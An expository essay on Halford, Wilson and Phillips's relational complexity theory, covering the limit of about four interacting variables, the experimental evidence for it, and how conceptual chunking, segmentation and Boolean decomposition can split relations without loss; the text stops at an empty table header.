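# Conceptual chunking and segmentation as ways around the limit on relational complexity

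## Relations, variables and the limit of about four

Relational complexity theory is an account in cognitive psychology of why some reasoning is hard. According to the theory, the difficulty of a decision depends on how many interacting variables a person must consider together, and adults can manage about four. Halford, Wilson and Phillips (1998), in *Processing capacity defined by relational complexity*, set out the theory and described two ways around the limit, which they call conceptual chunking and segmentation. Graeme Halford is a psychologist, and William Wilson and Steven Phillips came from computer science. The theory takes its notion of a relation partly from databases and its explanation of the limit from neural networks, which are programs that learn by adjusting large numbers of connections between simple units.

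Intelligence researchers and neuroscientists still use the theory. It also bears on the newer question of whether people can understand the concepts neural networks learn. A network may learn a concept that relates more variables than a person can relate at once, and it is unclear whether chunking or segmentation could convey that concept without losing part of it.

### Relations and their variables

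A relation is a set of tuples, or ordered lists. For example, the relation "larger than" contains the pair (cat, mouse) but not (mouse, cat). If S₁ to Sₙ are sets of possible values, a relation among n variables is a subset of S₁ × S₂ × … × Sₙ, the set of all ordered combinations of their values. The relation's arity, n, is the number of arguments it has, where an argument is a place to be filled.

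Halford and colleagues illustrate this with the choice of a restaurant. If the choice depends only on money, the relation is binary, a set of pairs that match each amount of money with one or more restaurants. If the importance of the occasion also matters, the relation is ternary, because describing it takes triples of money, importance and restaurant. A more important occasion calls for a more expensive restaurant, though it may influence a diner with plenty of money more than one with little. Hunger might also make the diner extravagant, unless the diner is really poor. Including hunger takes quadruples, so the relation is quaternary.

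The variables in this example interact, meaning that the effect of one depends on the values of others. For instance, the effect of hunger on the choice of restaurant depends on money. The restaurant chosen also counts as a variable, so by this count a limit of four variables allows three interacting causes and one effect.

Knowing a relation takes more than knowing one of its tuples. A person who has memorised that travelling 120 kilometres in two hours gives a velocity of 60 kilometres an hour knows only one triple of the ternary relation between distance, time and velocity. They are reasoning about the relation itself when they see that covering any given distance in half the time doubles the velocity.

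A quaternary relation is also larger than two binary relations, although both involve four arguments. If each variable can take ten values, the two binary relations have 200 possible pairs of values in total, while the quaternary relation has 10,000 possible quadruples. The quaternary relation also links six pairs of variables, while the binary relations link two.

Relational complexity is the number of interacting variables that a person must represent together in the hardest step of a task, using the least demanding strategy that people have for it. The number of steps does not affect it. Counting a box of peas takes many steps, but each requires hardly any capacity. The number of symbols is also a poor guide. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, a reply to commentators, argues this point. Suppose one set of problems consists of x + 4 = 7, x + 3 = 7, x + 4 = 8 and x + 3 = 8, and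 another of x + 1 = 7, x + 1 = 8, x + 1 = 5 and x + 1 = 6. Every equation has five symbols, but three things vary in the first set and only two in the second, because the 1 never changes. The paper says the second set should be easier, but offers this as intuition and reports no experiment on it.

### Storing and relating

Someone adding 79 and 86 mentally adds the 9 and the 6 to get 15, then must remember the 5 while adding the tens. Remembering the 5 is storage. Halford and colleagues use "processing" for work in which information constrains a decision, as when the 9 and the 6 together determine their sum. They apply their limit only to processing, and cite experiments in which holding items in short-term memory did not necessarily disrupt reasoning done at the same time.

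Remembering nine digits in order strains memory more than remembering three, but the relational complexity is the same. A person can store the list as pairs, each joining a position to a digit, so the authors' reply treats the task as binary at any length.

The two limits are easy to confuse because the numbers are close. *The Magical Mystery Four* puts the central store of working memory, which holds information in use for a short time, at three to five meaningful items in young adults. In *Relational Integration Demands Are Tracked by Temporally Delayed Neural Representations*, Robinson, Cocchi and colleagues (2025) varied the relational demand of a task while keeping its storage demand constant. Participants saw a four-by-four grid in which each shape may appear once per row and once per column, as in a small Sudoku, and worked out the shape in one marked cell. Binary puzzles required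 checking a single row or column, ternary puzzles a row and a column together, and quaternary puzzles several rows and columns. Participants could solve any puzzle in one step, so they never had to remember a partial result. The control is good but probably not perfect, since quaternary puzzles also require looking at more of the grid.

It is unclear whether storing and relating use different mechanisms. In *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, Oberauer (2019) gave people word lists of varying length and then tested them on one word. Errors rose with length, mostly because people gave a different word from the same list; they very rarely gave a word from outside it. Longer lists had impaired memory for bindings, the temporary links between each word and its place, but not memory for the words themselves. The limit on storage may therefore be partly a limit on relating. The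 debate is open, and *Fluid Intelligence Emerges from Representing Relations* lists slots, features, relations and interference among the rival explanations. The claim about four variables holds under any of them, because a decision that needs four variables jointly needs them whatever mechanism stores them.

### Why the limit counts variables

In 1956 the psychologist George Miller proposed that people can handle about seven chunks. A chunk is a unit that fills one argument place, whatever it contains. A digit, a letter and an English word are one chunk each. The word "cat" carries one bit of information if the only alternative was "dog", and five bits if it was one of 32 equally likely words, but it fills one place either way. Halford and colleagues reason that variables are like chunks in that each is an independent unit of arbitrary size. Later studies had lowered Miller's estimate to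 about four chunks, so Halford and colleagues infer a limit of about four variables.

That inference is the weakest part of the original case, because several of the studies measured how many items people recall or scan, and under the theory, holding items is different from relating them. *How many variables can humans process?* (2005) provided more direct evidence. People interpreting graphs did worse on four-way than on three-way interactions and performed at chance on five-way ones.

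Neural network models give a second reason for counting variables. In the model by Halford and colleagues, the network represents the name of a relation by one vector, an ordered list of numbers, and each argument by another. It then binds these vectors by multiplying every combination of their elements. With vectors of length n, a relation with a arguments needs n^(a+1) units. At length ten, a binary relation needs 1,000 units, a ternary one 10,000, a quaternary one 100,000 and a relation among five variables a million. As Halford and colleagues note in the preprint of the paper, the number of units grows exponentially with the number of variables but only polynomially with the size of the vectors.

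That formula does not give a specific limit of four, but a rival design by Lokendra Shastri and Venkat Ajjanagadde comes closer. The units that represent each component fire in their own time slot within a repeating cycle, and about five slots fit before neighbouring ones interfere. The relation's name takes one slot, which leaves about four for its arguments. Both models are idealised, so the agreement is only suggestive.

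The word "dimension" can mean either an argument of a relation or an element of a vector, and Halford and colleagues warn against confusing the two. A vector of several thousand numbers may represent one person or one colour and fill a single argument place. A concept's complexity for people therefore depends on how many variables it relates and how much the effect of each depends on the others, not on how many numbers a network uses to represent it.

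### "In parallel" and "about"

The limit applies to variables that people process in parallel, meaning variables that all bear on the same decision. Take the premises "John is smarter than Stan" and "Tom is smarter than John". The first puts John in first or second place among the three, and the second puts him in second or third. The reasoner has to consider both premises jointly to place him second, which requires relating three people. Putting eight items in order does not require a relation among all eight. In the reply's step-by-step analysis of the procedure, no decision relates more than three items.

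In a commentary published with the 1998 paper, Heath and Hayes listed the distinction between parallel and serial processes and the representativeness of the evidence among the paper's problems. Their concern about the distinction is fair if "parallel" means "at the same instant", because the components in the time-slot model fire one after another, many times over, and Halford and colleagues still count them as processed in parallel. It is safer to take "parallel" to mean that the components are jointly available for one decision, and this meaning is enough for the theory.

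The limit is soft, in that performance gets worse around it but does not abruptly stop. Estimates differ between studies, and capacity varies between people and grows with age. *Genetic Basis of a Cognitive Complexity Metric* gives two variables for most two-year-olds, three for most five-year-olds and four for young adults. Halford and colleagues allow that adults may sometimes relate more than four variables, with more errors, and speculate that creative thinking depends on doing so.

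The theory does not cover vision or learned associations. Vision handles enormous amounts of input, but it does so through specialised machinery that a person cannot redirect by thinking. Halford, Phillips and Wilson, in *Corresponding Levels of Structural Complexity in Cognitive Processes and Neural Nets*, describe the simplest kind of association as a direct link from input to output with no internal representation in between. After pigeons are trained on neighbouring pairs in a series (choose A over B, B over C, and so on), they tend to choose B over D, as if they had reasoned that B ranks higher. A model containing only learned strengths of preference explains this behaviour well. Correct answers are therefore weak evidence that a bird or a person has grasped a relation. Someone who learns from feedback to sort examples by a rule with many variables might also be relying on learned associations.

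### Access in every direction

A better sign that someone understands a relation is omnidirectional access, which is Halford and colleagues' term for the ability to recover any one component of a relation from the rest. For example, a person can name the child given "mother of" and the woman, the woman given "mother of" and the child, and the relation given the woman and the child. Similarly, someone who knows addition can solve both 3 + 2 = ? and 3 + ? = 5. Some directions may be harder than others, and a query may have several right answers, as when a woman has more than one child.

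For relations among quantities, we can therefore test whether a person holds a concept intact by asking how any one variable changes when the others do. With velocity, the person should be able to say that the time quadruples if the distance doubles and the velocity halves. A driver who can only read the speedometer fails this test. But someone with a pencil and a learned formula can pass it one step at a time, so a pass shows access to the whole relation, but not that the person ever related all its variables in one decision.

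Conceptual chunking and segmentation both affect a person's access to the relations among variables. In conceptual chunking, a person recodes several variables as one, as when a driver treats velocity as a single number, so the relation they are considering has fewer arguments. While the variables are chunked, the person cannot access the relations among them.

In segmentation, a person breaks a task into steps that each stay within capacity and does them one after another, as in adding long numbers column by column. Planning the steps without a teacher depends on representing how the parts of the task relate.

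Juan Pascual-Leone, another commentator, objected that chunking and segmentation are loopholes for explaining away awkward results. If people do well on a task with six variables, a defender of the limit can always say that they must have chunked. The authors reply that the analysis has to start from a model of how people perform the task, with independent evidence for that model. This answers the objection only for tasks that have such a model.

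### From the limit to neural networks

Adults understand many concepts that involve more than four variables, such as acceleration, and the three authors' theory is that they do so by chunking and segmentation. A more pessimistic argument combines the limit of about four variables with a premise about features in neural networks, which are directions or units in a network's internal activity that researchers treat as standing for something. The premise is that some features might depend on many variables at once, in a way that no set of smaller relations could reproduce. This is a conjecture that experiments on human reasoning cannot settle.

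The argument also needs the costs of chunking and segmentation to be lasting ones. Halford and colleagues say only that chunking makes some relations temporarily inaccessible, and a teacher can supply a plan that the learner could not have devised. With "whole" meaning access in every direction, the argument runs:

1. People can relate about four variables in one decision.
2. Some concepts learned by neural networks relate more variables than that, and nobody can split them into smaller relations without loss.
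3. A chunk hides the relations among the variables inside it.
4. Segmentation needs a plan, and it needs intermediate variables, new quantities that pass a result from one step to the next, to carry everything the later steps require.
5. Such concepts would therefore not reach people whole.

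## Tests of the limit when people cannot chunk or segment

A test of whether people can relate only about four variables in one decision has to prevent both conceptual chunking and segmentation. Someone who already treats three of the variables as a single unit, or who has found a way to do the task in steps, may succeed with six variables without ever relating more than three at once.

The test also needs questions that people will get wrong if they respond to overload by simplifying the problem. Halford and colleagues note that people may do this, much as a researcher might run an experiment with three factors but analyse them only two at a time. Most of the researcher's conclusions would be right, but the analysis would miss anything that depends on all three factors together.

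Novel material prevents chunking, because people form a chunk only after repeatedly experiencing the same elements together. The subject matter can still be familiar. For example, people know what "taller than" means but have not already learned John, Tom and Peter, in that order, as a unit. Anything that stays constant throughout the task must be excluded when counting the task's relational complexity, because people chunk constants easily.

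Interactions make segmentation difficult. Suppose that in rich soil, watering adds 6 centimetres to a plant's growth in the sun and 2 centimetres in the shade. The effect of water depends on light, and the size of this two-way interaction is 6 − 2 = 4. In poor soil, watering adds 3 centimetres in the sun and 2 in the shade, so the interaction is only 1. The three-way interaction between water, light and soil is then 4 − 1 = 3. A description of water's effect that leaves out light or soil will be wrong for some of the plants.

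For k causes with two values each, coded as +1 and −1, the size of the interaction is

I = Σ s₁s₂…sₖ · y(s₁, s₂, …, sₖ),

where y is the outcome and the sum runs over all 2ᵏ combinations of values. Someone with a pencil can work through this sum one term at a time, however many causes there are. So interactions do not make segmentation impossible. They make it hard for a person who is working mentally and has no ready-made procedure, which is why *How many variables can humans process?* describes decomposition into smaller subtasks as "constrained".

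### Describing interactions in graphs

Halford's group first asked academic staff and graduate students with experience of statistical interactions to name the most complex interaction they could interpret unambiguously and with confidence. Ten said two-way, 14 said three-way and six said four-way. Halford and colleagues attributed the spread to the imprecision of the test and took the most common answer as their estimate. Some of the spread may be real, though, since capacity varies between people. The survey also recorded what people thought they could do without testing them, and those with years of practice may have learned to recognise common patterns of interaction as chunks.

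Halford, Rosemary Baker, Julie McCredden and John Bain then tested thirty academics. The University of Queensland's news release *How much information is too much information?* (2005) describes the task. The academics received incomplete descriptions of interactions, with bar graphs of those interactions, and had to complete each description to match the graphs. Both speed and accuracy fell significantly from three-way to four-way interactions, and performance on five-way interactions was at chance. Confidence fell too. One comment about the four-way problems was "Everything fell apart and I had to go back".

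Whether this puts the limit at four variables depends on whether the outcome is counted as a variable. Halford and colleagues count it in the 1998 paper, as in the example of choosing a restaurant, so a three-way interaction relates four variables. *How many variables can humans process?* bases the number of variables on the order of the interaction, and in the University of Queensland release Halford calls a four-way interaction a four-dimensional task. A graph of a four-way interaction therefore has five variables by the earlier count and four by the later one.

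| Interaction | Variables, causes only | Variables, causes and outcome | Performance of the academics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-way | 3 | 4 | Best of the three |
| Four-way | 4 | 5 | Significantly slower and less accurate |
| Five-way | 5 | 6 | At chance |

The 1998 count is more consistent because it includes the height of the bars. That height varies, nobody can describe the interaction without it, and the theory counts every argument that can take different values. On this count, people handle four variables reasonably well, struggle with five and fail at six, which fits a soft limit of about four. On the other count, people already struggle with four. On either count, most of these academics could handle three interacting causes, and none could reliably handle five.

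It matters that the participants were academics, because people without training fail much earlier. In *Comparing the Efficacy of Static and Dynamic Graph Types*, Hood, Graber and Brase (2020) gave 128 undergraduates a short tutorial and then 48 graphs, each showing three continuous variables. The students had to say whether each graph showed separate effects of the two causes, an interaction, both or neither. They were fairly accurate when there was no interaction but struggled with two-way interactions in all four graph formats, including one they could rotate on screen. A two-way interaction relates only three variables, and the theory says a typical five-year-old can relate that many. The students probably struggled because they didn't know what an interaction looks like. The academics could describe three-way interactions clearly, so a lack of this knowledge is unlikely to explain why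 they failed on more complex ones.

The format of a graph can also affect how well people understand it when the relation stays the same. Ali recorded people thinking aloud as they tried to understand bar or line graphs of three variables. A significant proportion of those given line graphs misread them or could not interpret them at all, but nobody made these errors with bar graphs. A score on a graph task therefore depends on the display as well as the number of variables.

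A more serious doubt is whether people relate several bars at once at all. In *Reading a Graph Is Like Reading a Paragraph* (2024), Boger and Franconeri showed people graphs with only four or six bars for 15 seconds and asked them to remember at least two interesting patterns. Every graph contained something improbable. In one, a phone's battery lasted longer on video calls than on audio calls, and in another, a burger with fries had fewer calories than the burger alone. When the two relevant bars were apart, 58 percent of viewers missed the phone oddity and 54 percent missed the meal oddity. These figures fell to 32 and 24 percent when the bars were next to each other. In a smaller exploratory test, a graph showed a child growing shorter between the ages of 10 and 12. Nobody missed this when the bars were together, but 44 percent did when they were apart.

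Boger and Franconeri conclude that people extract relations from a graph slowly, perhaps one at a time. This does not show that people can relate only two things. Their viewers could look at whatever they liked, and four bars form six pairs, so viewers might have missed a pair they were able to compare. But the finding suggests that the academics reached their answers by making many small comparisons in turn and combining the results.

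If so, the number of comparisons might explain part of the decline. A two-way interaction takes three comparisons, two between bars and one between their results. A three-way interaction takes seven, a four-way interaction 15 and a five-way interaction 31. Suppose a reader gets each comparison right 97 percent of the time, and any mistake makes the answer wrong. The reader would then be right about 91 percent of the time on two-way interactions, 81 percent on three-way, 63 percent on four-way and 39 percent on five-way. These figures are illustrative and not fitted to the data, but they show that performance can fall steeply even if there is no limit on how many variables a person can relate.

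A better control would keep the number of bars constant. Sixteen bars can show four causes with two values each, or two causes with four values each. If people did much worse with four causes, the number of interacting variables would be a more convincing explanation than the number of bars they had to read.

### Joining two premises

Reasoning about order involves fewer variables but allows tighter control. Murray Maybery, John Bain and Halford (1986) studied what happens when people combine two premises, such as those that place John between Tom and Stan. Taking in either premise requires only a binary relation, but combining them requires a ternary one. If the number of variables determines the load, reasoning should be hardest when people take in the second premise, not when they read the first or answer the question.

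The experimenters presented the problem in stages. Participants saw the second premise only after signalling that they had taken in the first. When they signalled that they had combined the two, a test statement appeared, and they pressed one of two buttons to show whether it was consistent with the premises. At various points a tone sounded, and participants had to say "beep" as quickly as possible. A slower "beep" indicates that the main task is using more of their capacity.

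In the control task, participants checked premises that could not be combined, such as "Tom is smarter than John" and "Peter is smarter than Stan". Halford and colleagues report that, as predicted, participants responded more slowly to the tone during the second premise when they had to combine the premises, and that the control task did not produce the same effect. The experimenters also ruled out interference between the spoken response and the main task as an explanation. Negative wording, as in "John is not as tall as Tom", added less load than combining the premises did, although earlier theorists had thought it was a major source of difficulty.

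The control is a good one because it closely matches the main task and because it mentions four people, while the main task mentions only three. If the load came from the number of names people had to remember, the control should have been harder.

An older experiment by Michael Posner and Stephen Boies suggests a similar effect at a lower level of relational complexity. Participants saw one letter and then another, and decided whether the two matched. They responded more slowly to a probe when the second letter appeared. Halford and colleagues interpret this as the difference between recognising a letter, which is a unary relation (one argument), and comparing two letters, which is a binary relation (two arguments). This evidence is harder to interpret, because comparing the letters may also require retrieving their names from memory.

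Glenda Andrews and Halford compared a task that young children could segment with one that they could not. They gave the children premises such as "red above green" and "green above blue". Some children built a tower from the blocks, which they could do by using one premise at a time. Others had to predict whether red or blue would be higher, which meant using both premises in one decision. Building was easier, and the number of relations per decision seems to explain this better than the handling of real blocks does. When the experimenters varied that number and kept the format the same, it accounted for most of the variation in performance, and the difference between building and predicting no longer had a significant effect of its own.

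In a related task with a tower of five blocks, the children first worked out the positions of the second and fourth blocks and then placed the third. A child who had put the whole series in order should find that last step easy. According to *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, children who had the second and fourth blocks right placed the third correctly 42 percent of the time at age four and 95 percent at age six.

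These experiments are good evidence that relating three things takes more mental effort than relating two, and that the extra effort occurs at the decision that combines them. None of the experiments requires anyone to relate five variables, so they cannot establish the upper limit for adults.

### Sentences that people cannot take in pieces

Language provides a test that does reach five. In the sentence "The boy the girl the man saw met slept", the man saw the girl, the girl met the boy, and the boy slept. The reader has to fill five roles: the subjects of three verbs and the objects of two. Linguists call such sentences centre-embedded, because each clause sits inside another. All three nouns come before any of the verbs, and the meanings of the words don't help, since boys, girls and men can all see, meet and sleep. The reader therefore has to assign the nouns to their roles more or less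 together.

The same content is easy to understand when the clauses follow one another, as in "The man saw the girl that met the boy that slept", a structure linguists call right-branching. The sentence has the same five roles, but readers can segment it by finishing each clause before starting the next. This makes the right-branching structure a natural control.

Andrews and Halford (1994) asked people to rate how easy sentences of both kinds were to understand. "The emu that the kangaroo passed slept" has three roles, "The baker that the fireman introduced the doctor to died" has four, and "The clown that the teacher that the actor liked watched laughed" has five. Rated difficulty rose with the number of roles, and it rose more steeply for centre-embedded sentences. Participants could also mark a sentence as incomprehensible, which they did only for sentences with four or five roles. Halford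 and colleagues report that 88 percent of these judgments were about five-role sentences, and 96 percent of those were about the centre-embedded versions.

The right-branching control shows that five roles are hard for readers when they cannot deal with them a few at a time, as the theory predicts. The sentences are less helpful in separating four roles from five. The four-role example has one clause inside another, but the five-role example adds a second level of embedding, which could be what makes it incomprehensible. Ratings also measure how hard a sentence feels, and a person may misunderstand a sentence that feels easy.

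In later experiments, psychology students answered questions instead, such as who touched whom, after reading each sentence at their own pace. In the first experiment, the sentences had three to five roles, and the students answered 91 percent of questions correctly for right-branching sentences and 76 percent for centre-embedded ones. They also did a reading span test, in which they judged whether sentences made sense while remembering the last word of each, and a reasoning task, in which they used a jumbled set of premises to put three, four or five letters in order. The premises stayed on the screen, so the students had little to store in memory.

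Scores on the letter task predicted comprehension of centre-embedded sentences much better than reading span did. The letter task independently accounted for 38 percent of the differences between students, and reading span for about 4 percent. When the analysis controlled for comprehension of the easier sentences, the letter task still accounted for 31 percent, but reading span no longer made a significant contribution. A third experiment used memory for digits instead of reading span, and replaced the letter task with Latin squares, the Sudoku-like grids that Robinson and colleagues used. The Latin squares also made an independent contribution, though a smaller one, and memory for digits did not.

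This is evidence that relating and storing are at least partly different abilities, since ordering letters has little in common with reading apart from the need to combine relations. It does not support a break at four roles, because the pattern of results hardly changed when the researchers left out the five-role sentences, and then the four-role ones too.

The letter task's count of variables is also questionable. Its designers treated a series of five letters as roughly a five-variable relation, provided that people combine the premises in one decision. They jumbled the premises and added a redundant one to discourage people from building the series letter by letter. But *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective* analyzes almost exactly this kind of ordering and concludes that it never requires relating more than three items at once. Without separate evidence of how the students ordered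 the letters, a correct five-letter answer does not show that anyone related five variables at once.

### Other explanations of the limit

Perhaps people can relate about four variables only because they can store about four items, the limit that Cowan (2001) argued for in *The magical number 4 in short-term memory*. There is fairly good evidence against the simplest version of this idea. Combining premises is harder than remembering more names without combining them, and Robinson and colleagues found effects of relational demand in grids that required no memory for partial results. Relating variables therefore requires more than storing them. Storage capacity may still set the limit on how many variables people can relate, since a person cannot relate a variable they have lost track of.

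A second explanation comes from ACT-R, a computer model of thought developed by the psychologist John Anderson. The model divides a fixed amount of activation, which makes facts easier to retrieve from memory, among the elements of the current goal. Three elements get a third each and five get a fifth each, so retrieval becomes slower and less reliable as the number of elements grows. This division gives no reason for a limit at four in particular. Halford and colleagues object that limits on activation do not provide a general measure of task complexity. That is a fair point about comparing tasks, but activation could still be the mechanism that makes complex relations hard.

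Oberauer attributes the limit to bindings, the links between items and their places. His word-list experiments support this whether memory is modeled as all-or-none or as varying continuously in strength. If the same idea applies to relations, a person who tries to relate five variables would still know all five values but mix up which value belongs to which variable.

This extension predicts that if people fail because they confuse bindings, a sentence should be easier when only one assignment of nouns to roles makes sense, as when the nouns are "boy" and "puppy" and the verb is "pat". In the 1994 ratings, such content affected how difficult people found the sentences, but less than structure did, and it had no effect on which sentences they judged incomprehensible. This counts slightly against confusion as the whole explanation. A better test would check whether people who misunderstand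 a five-role sentence have the right nouns in the wrong roles.

Relational complexity does not always have a clear effect on reasoning. *Analogical reasoning and working memory*, a doctoral thesis from Durham University, found that working memory influenced how well people solved analogies, but that the effects of relational complexity were "not as evident as might have been supposed". It points instead to differences in how efficiently people process information. One experiment added a second task to increase the load, but the scores varied too little to be informative. The thesis gives reason to doubt that the number of variables dominates every kind of reasoning, but it does not directly test the limit, because an analogy may let people work with one familiar relation at a time.

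### Is the number four secure?

Most of the experiments cannot establish the adult limit, because they never go past four variables. Premise integration tasks compare two variables with three, and the Latin square tasks, including those in the 2025 work by Robinson and colleagues, range from two to four. These experiments show that performance worsens with each additional variable, but their results would have been the same if the adult limit were six.

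The graphs and the centre-embedded sentences do go further, but in both of them something else changes along with the number of variables. Each additional cause at least doubles the number of bars, and the fifth role adds a second level of embedding. People have serious difficulty at around five variables in both tasks, which is unlikely to be a coincidence, since the tasks have little else in common. But the agreement is looser than it appears, because a variable is a cause or an outcome in the graphs and a grammatical role in the sentences.

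The steep decline is well supported. Four variables is a reasonable estimate of the limit, but it could be off by one or more in either direction, because it depends mainly on data from 30 academics and on whether the outcome is counted as a variable. A range of three to five would fit the evidence about as well, though some people and tasks would fall outside it.

This uncertainty does not undermine the pessimistic argument about neural networks, which requires only the weaker premise that people cannot relate many variables in one decision. Ten interacting variables are too many by every estimate. The uncertainty does matter for a concept with five or six variables, because some people might grasp it directly, with effort and a fair number of mistakes, without needing to chunk or segment it.

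## When a relation can be split without losing information

A relation with many variables is sometimes several smaller relations put together. In *Separating Relational from Item Load Effects in Paired Recognition*, Phillips and Niki (2002) point out that "John owns a house and a car and a cat" mentions four things but carries the same information as three pairs of owner and object. A person could learn those pairs one at a time.

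Halford and colleagues use what they call the reduction technique to test whether a relation can be split without losing information. They split the relation into smaller ones, join these and compare the result with the original. If the two are identical, the relation is decomposable, and its effective complexity is the arity of the largest piece.

The technique borrows two operations from databases. A projection removes one or more columns from a table and deletes any resulting duplicate rows. A join combines rows from two tables when they have the same value in a shared column.

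### Splitting a table and rejoining it

Halford and colleagues start with three facts about who played what, and where.

| Person | Game | Location |
|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school |
| John | soccer | park |
| Mark | soccer | park |

Suppose a table has three rows: John played tennis at the school, John played soccer at the park, and Mark played soccer at the park. The relation has three variables (person, game and location), but its effective complexity is only binary. It can be split into two projections, one keeping person and game and the other keeping game and location. Joining them on the game gives back exactly the original three rows, because the game determines the location, whoever is playing.

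If we add a fourth fact, that Mark also played soccer at the school, then soccer goes with two locations, and the same split and join gives five rows.

| Person | Game | Location | One of the four facts? |
|---|---|---|---|
| John | tennis | school | Yes |
| John | soccer | park | Yes |
| John | soccer | school | No |
| Mark | soccer | park | Yes |
| Mark | soccer | school | Yes |

The rejoined table is longer but contains less information, because the two smaller tables don't show that the third row is false. Splitting along the person or the location also fails, producing two false rows each time. Halford and colleagues conclude that the relation is now truly ternary.

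The paper tries only two smaller tables at a time, but some relations can be rebuilt only from all three pairs of columns. Here the third table doesn't help. John played soccer, John played at the school, and somebody played soccer at the school, so joining all three tables still produces the false row in which John played soccer at the school. The paper is right that this relation can't be split without losing information.

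Halford and colleagues' argument is weaker for transitive inference, their main example of a ternary task. They use a table of the valid inferences about four people, a, b, c and d, in order of height. Each row contains two premises and a conclusion, such as "a is taller than c, c is taller than d, so a is taller than d". Splitting the table into two that share the second premise, then rejoining them, produces invalid inferences such as "a is taller than c, c is taller than d, so b is taller than d". Halford and colleagues infer that no collection of binary relations can replace the table. But a third table, which pairs first premises with conclusions, never pairs "a is taller than c" with a conclusion about b. Joining all three tables removes the invalid rows and reproduces the original relation exactly.

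So the technique alone doesn't show that transitive inference is ternary. Better evidence comes from the experiments in which people responded more slowly to a tone while combining two premises. Three small tables may hold all the information in a relation, but a person still has to combine them to reach the conclusion, and that step seems to create the load.

The result also depends on having the whole set of facts. A single fact, such as "John played cricket at the Oval on Sunday", can be rejoined exactly however it is split. *Relational Complexity Metric Is Effective*, the authors' reply to commentators, therefore calls the complexity of this fact indeterminate, even though the fact has four arguments.

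### Relations that need a new variable

Some relations cannot be recovered from any set of projections. Halford and colleagues give the example x > yz, where x, y and z are positive rational numbers. The values x = 5, y = 2 and z = 3 do not fit, since 5 is less than 6. Yet every pair of these values occurs in the relation: 5 and 2 when z is 1, 5 and 3 when y is 1, and 2 and 3 when x is 7. The same is true of any three positive rational numbers. Each two-column table therefore contains every possible pair, and joining all three tables gives every possible triple.

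Projections use only the variables that are already in the relation. Adding an intermediate variable p for the product yz splits x > yz into p = yz and x > p. Joining these on p and then dropping p recovers x > yz exactly.

This does not reduce the complexity, because p = yz still relates three variables, but splitting a longer product does. The relation x > uvwyz has six variables, but a person can multiply two numbers at a time and then compare x with the final product, so no step relates more than three variables, however many factors there are.

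Parity is a more extreme case. The parity of a string of bits (zeros and ones) is 1 if the number of ones is odd and 0 if it is even. For six bits, the relation between the bits and their parity has seven variables and 64 rows. Removing any one column leaves all 64 possible combinations of the other six variables, so no projection contains any information, and a person who knows only five of the bits can't tell anything about the parity.

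A running result makes the task easy. It starts as the first bit, and each later bit changes it according to this table.

| Running result | Next bit | New running result |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

For the string 101101, the running result is 1, 1, 0, 1, 1 and finally 0, which is correct because the string has four ones. Six bits take five of these steps and a thousand bits take 999, but each step relates only three variables.

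Parity is awkward for a theory that treats interactions as the main obstacle to segmentation. The formula for interaction size gives six-bit parity a score of 32, the maximum for a relation with six binary causes and a yes-or-no outcome, and parity has no simpler effects. Yet anyone who knows the procedure can work it out with little effort. A strong interaction shows that projections will fail, but an intermediate variable may still make segmentation possible.

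Neither way of splitting a relation is always better. Reconstructability analysis rebuilds a function from smaller tables, while Ashenhurst-Curtis decomposition introduces intermediate variables. In *A Comparison of Modified Reconstructability Analysis and Ashenhurst-Curtis Decomposition of Boolean Functions*, Al-Rabadi, Zwick and Perkowski (2004) compared a modified version of the first with the second on functions with three inputs, each 0 or 1. The modified version did better on a measure of complexity suited to machine learning, but the two were comparable on the number of logic gates, which matters to circuit designers.

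### When a chunk loses nothing

In the 1950s Robert Ashenhurst worked out when an intermediate variable can replace a block of inputs in a logic circuit. A chunk replaces a block of variables in the same way, so his test also gives an exact condition for lossless chunking.

*Algebraic Diversity of Switching Functions* (Thornton, 2026) uses the example of a comparator, a circuit that decides whether one two-digit binary number, A, is larger than another, B. The four digits and the answer make five variables. A chart can show whether the two leading digits can form a chunk. It has a column for each setting of those digits and a row for each setting of the other two, and each cell contains 1 if A is larger and 0 if it is not.

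| Last digits of A and B | Leading digits 0 and 0 | Leading digits 0 and 1 | Leading digits 1 and 0 | Leading digits 1 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The first and last columns are identical. If the leading digits are equal, the answer doesn't depend on whether both are 0 or both are 1. The chunk therefore needs only three values: A ahead, B ahead and level. Forming it relates three variables and using it relates four (the chunk, the two last digits and the answer), so the five-variable relation now fits within the limit.

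Two settings of a block can share a value of the chunk only if their columns in the chart are identical. If the columns differ anywhere, the two settings lead to different answers in some situation, and the chunk would not show which answer is right. The smallest lossless chunk therefore has exactly as many values as the chart has distinct columns.

Kalla's *Decomposition of Boolean Functions* gives an example with four inputs, w, x, y and z. When w and z are equal, the output is the opposite of x, and when they differ, it is the same as y. The four settings of w and z produce only two different columns, so a yes-or-no chunk for "w and z match" is enough to replace w and z.

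Lee and Ye show in *A Relational Approach to Functional Decomposition of Logic Circuits* that merging identical columns of the chart follows the same logic as splitting a database table. Once the table has an extra column for the intermediate variable, it can be split along that column and rejoined without false rows. The chart shows what the extra column has to contain.

The reply describes chunks in similar terms. A velocity of 60 kilometres an hour stands for a class of cases, including 60 kilometres in one hour and 120 kilometres in two. Whether the chunk loses information depends on what else the relation contains. These two journeys have identical columns if the question is whether the driver's average speed was over 50 kilometres an hour, but not if it is whether the driver got home within 90 minutes, which can't be determined from velocity alone. Even a chunk that is lossless for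 one question doesn't show which of its settings occurred.

A block can also pass on more than one result. *Practical Boolean Decomposition for Delay-driven LUT Mapping* (2024), which deals with circuits built from small lookup tables, gives an example in which three tables of five inputs each replace a function of eight inputs. Two of the tables summarise a block of five variables in two bits, and the third combines those bits with the other three inputs. This is a real saving for a circuit, but it would not help a person much, since each table still relates six variables when the output counts as one.

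### Relations with no pattern

Lossless chunks are small when many settings of a block are interchangeable. Thornton's majority function, for example, gives 1 when at least three of its five inputs are 1. The inputs have 32 possible settings, but only the number of ones matters, so the settings fall into six classes.

A relation without a pattern has few interchangeable settings. Suppose a coin flip decides the output for each of the 64 settings of six binary inputs. The table below shows the average result of combining some of the inputs into a single chunk.

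| Inputs in the chunk | Settings of those inputs | Values the chunk needs, on average | Variables in forming the chunk | Variables in using the chunk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
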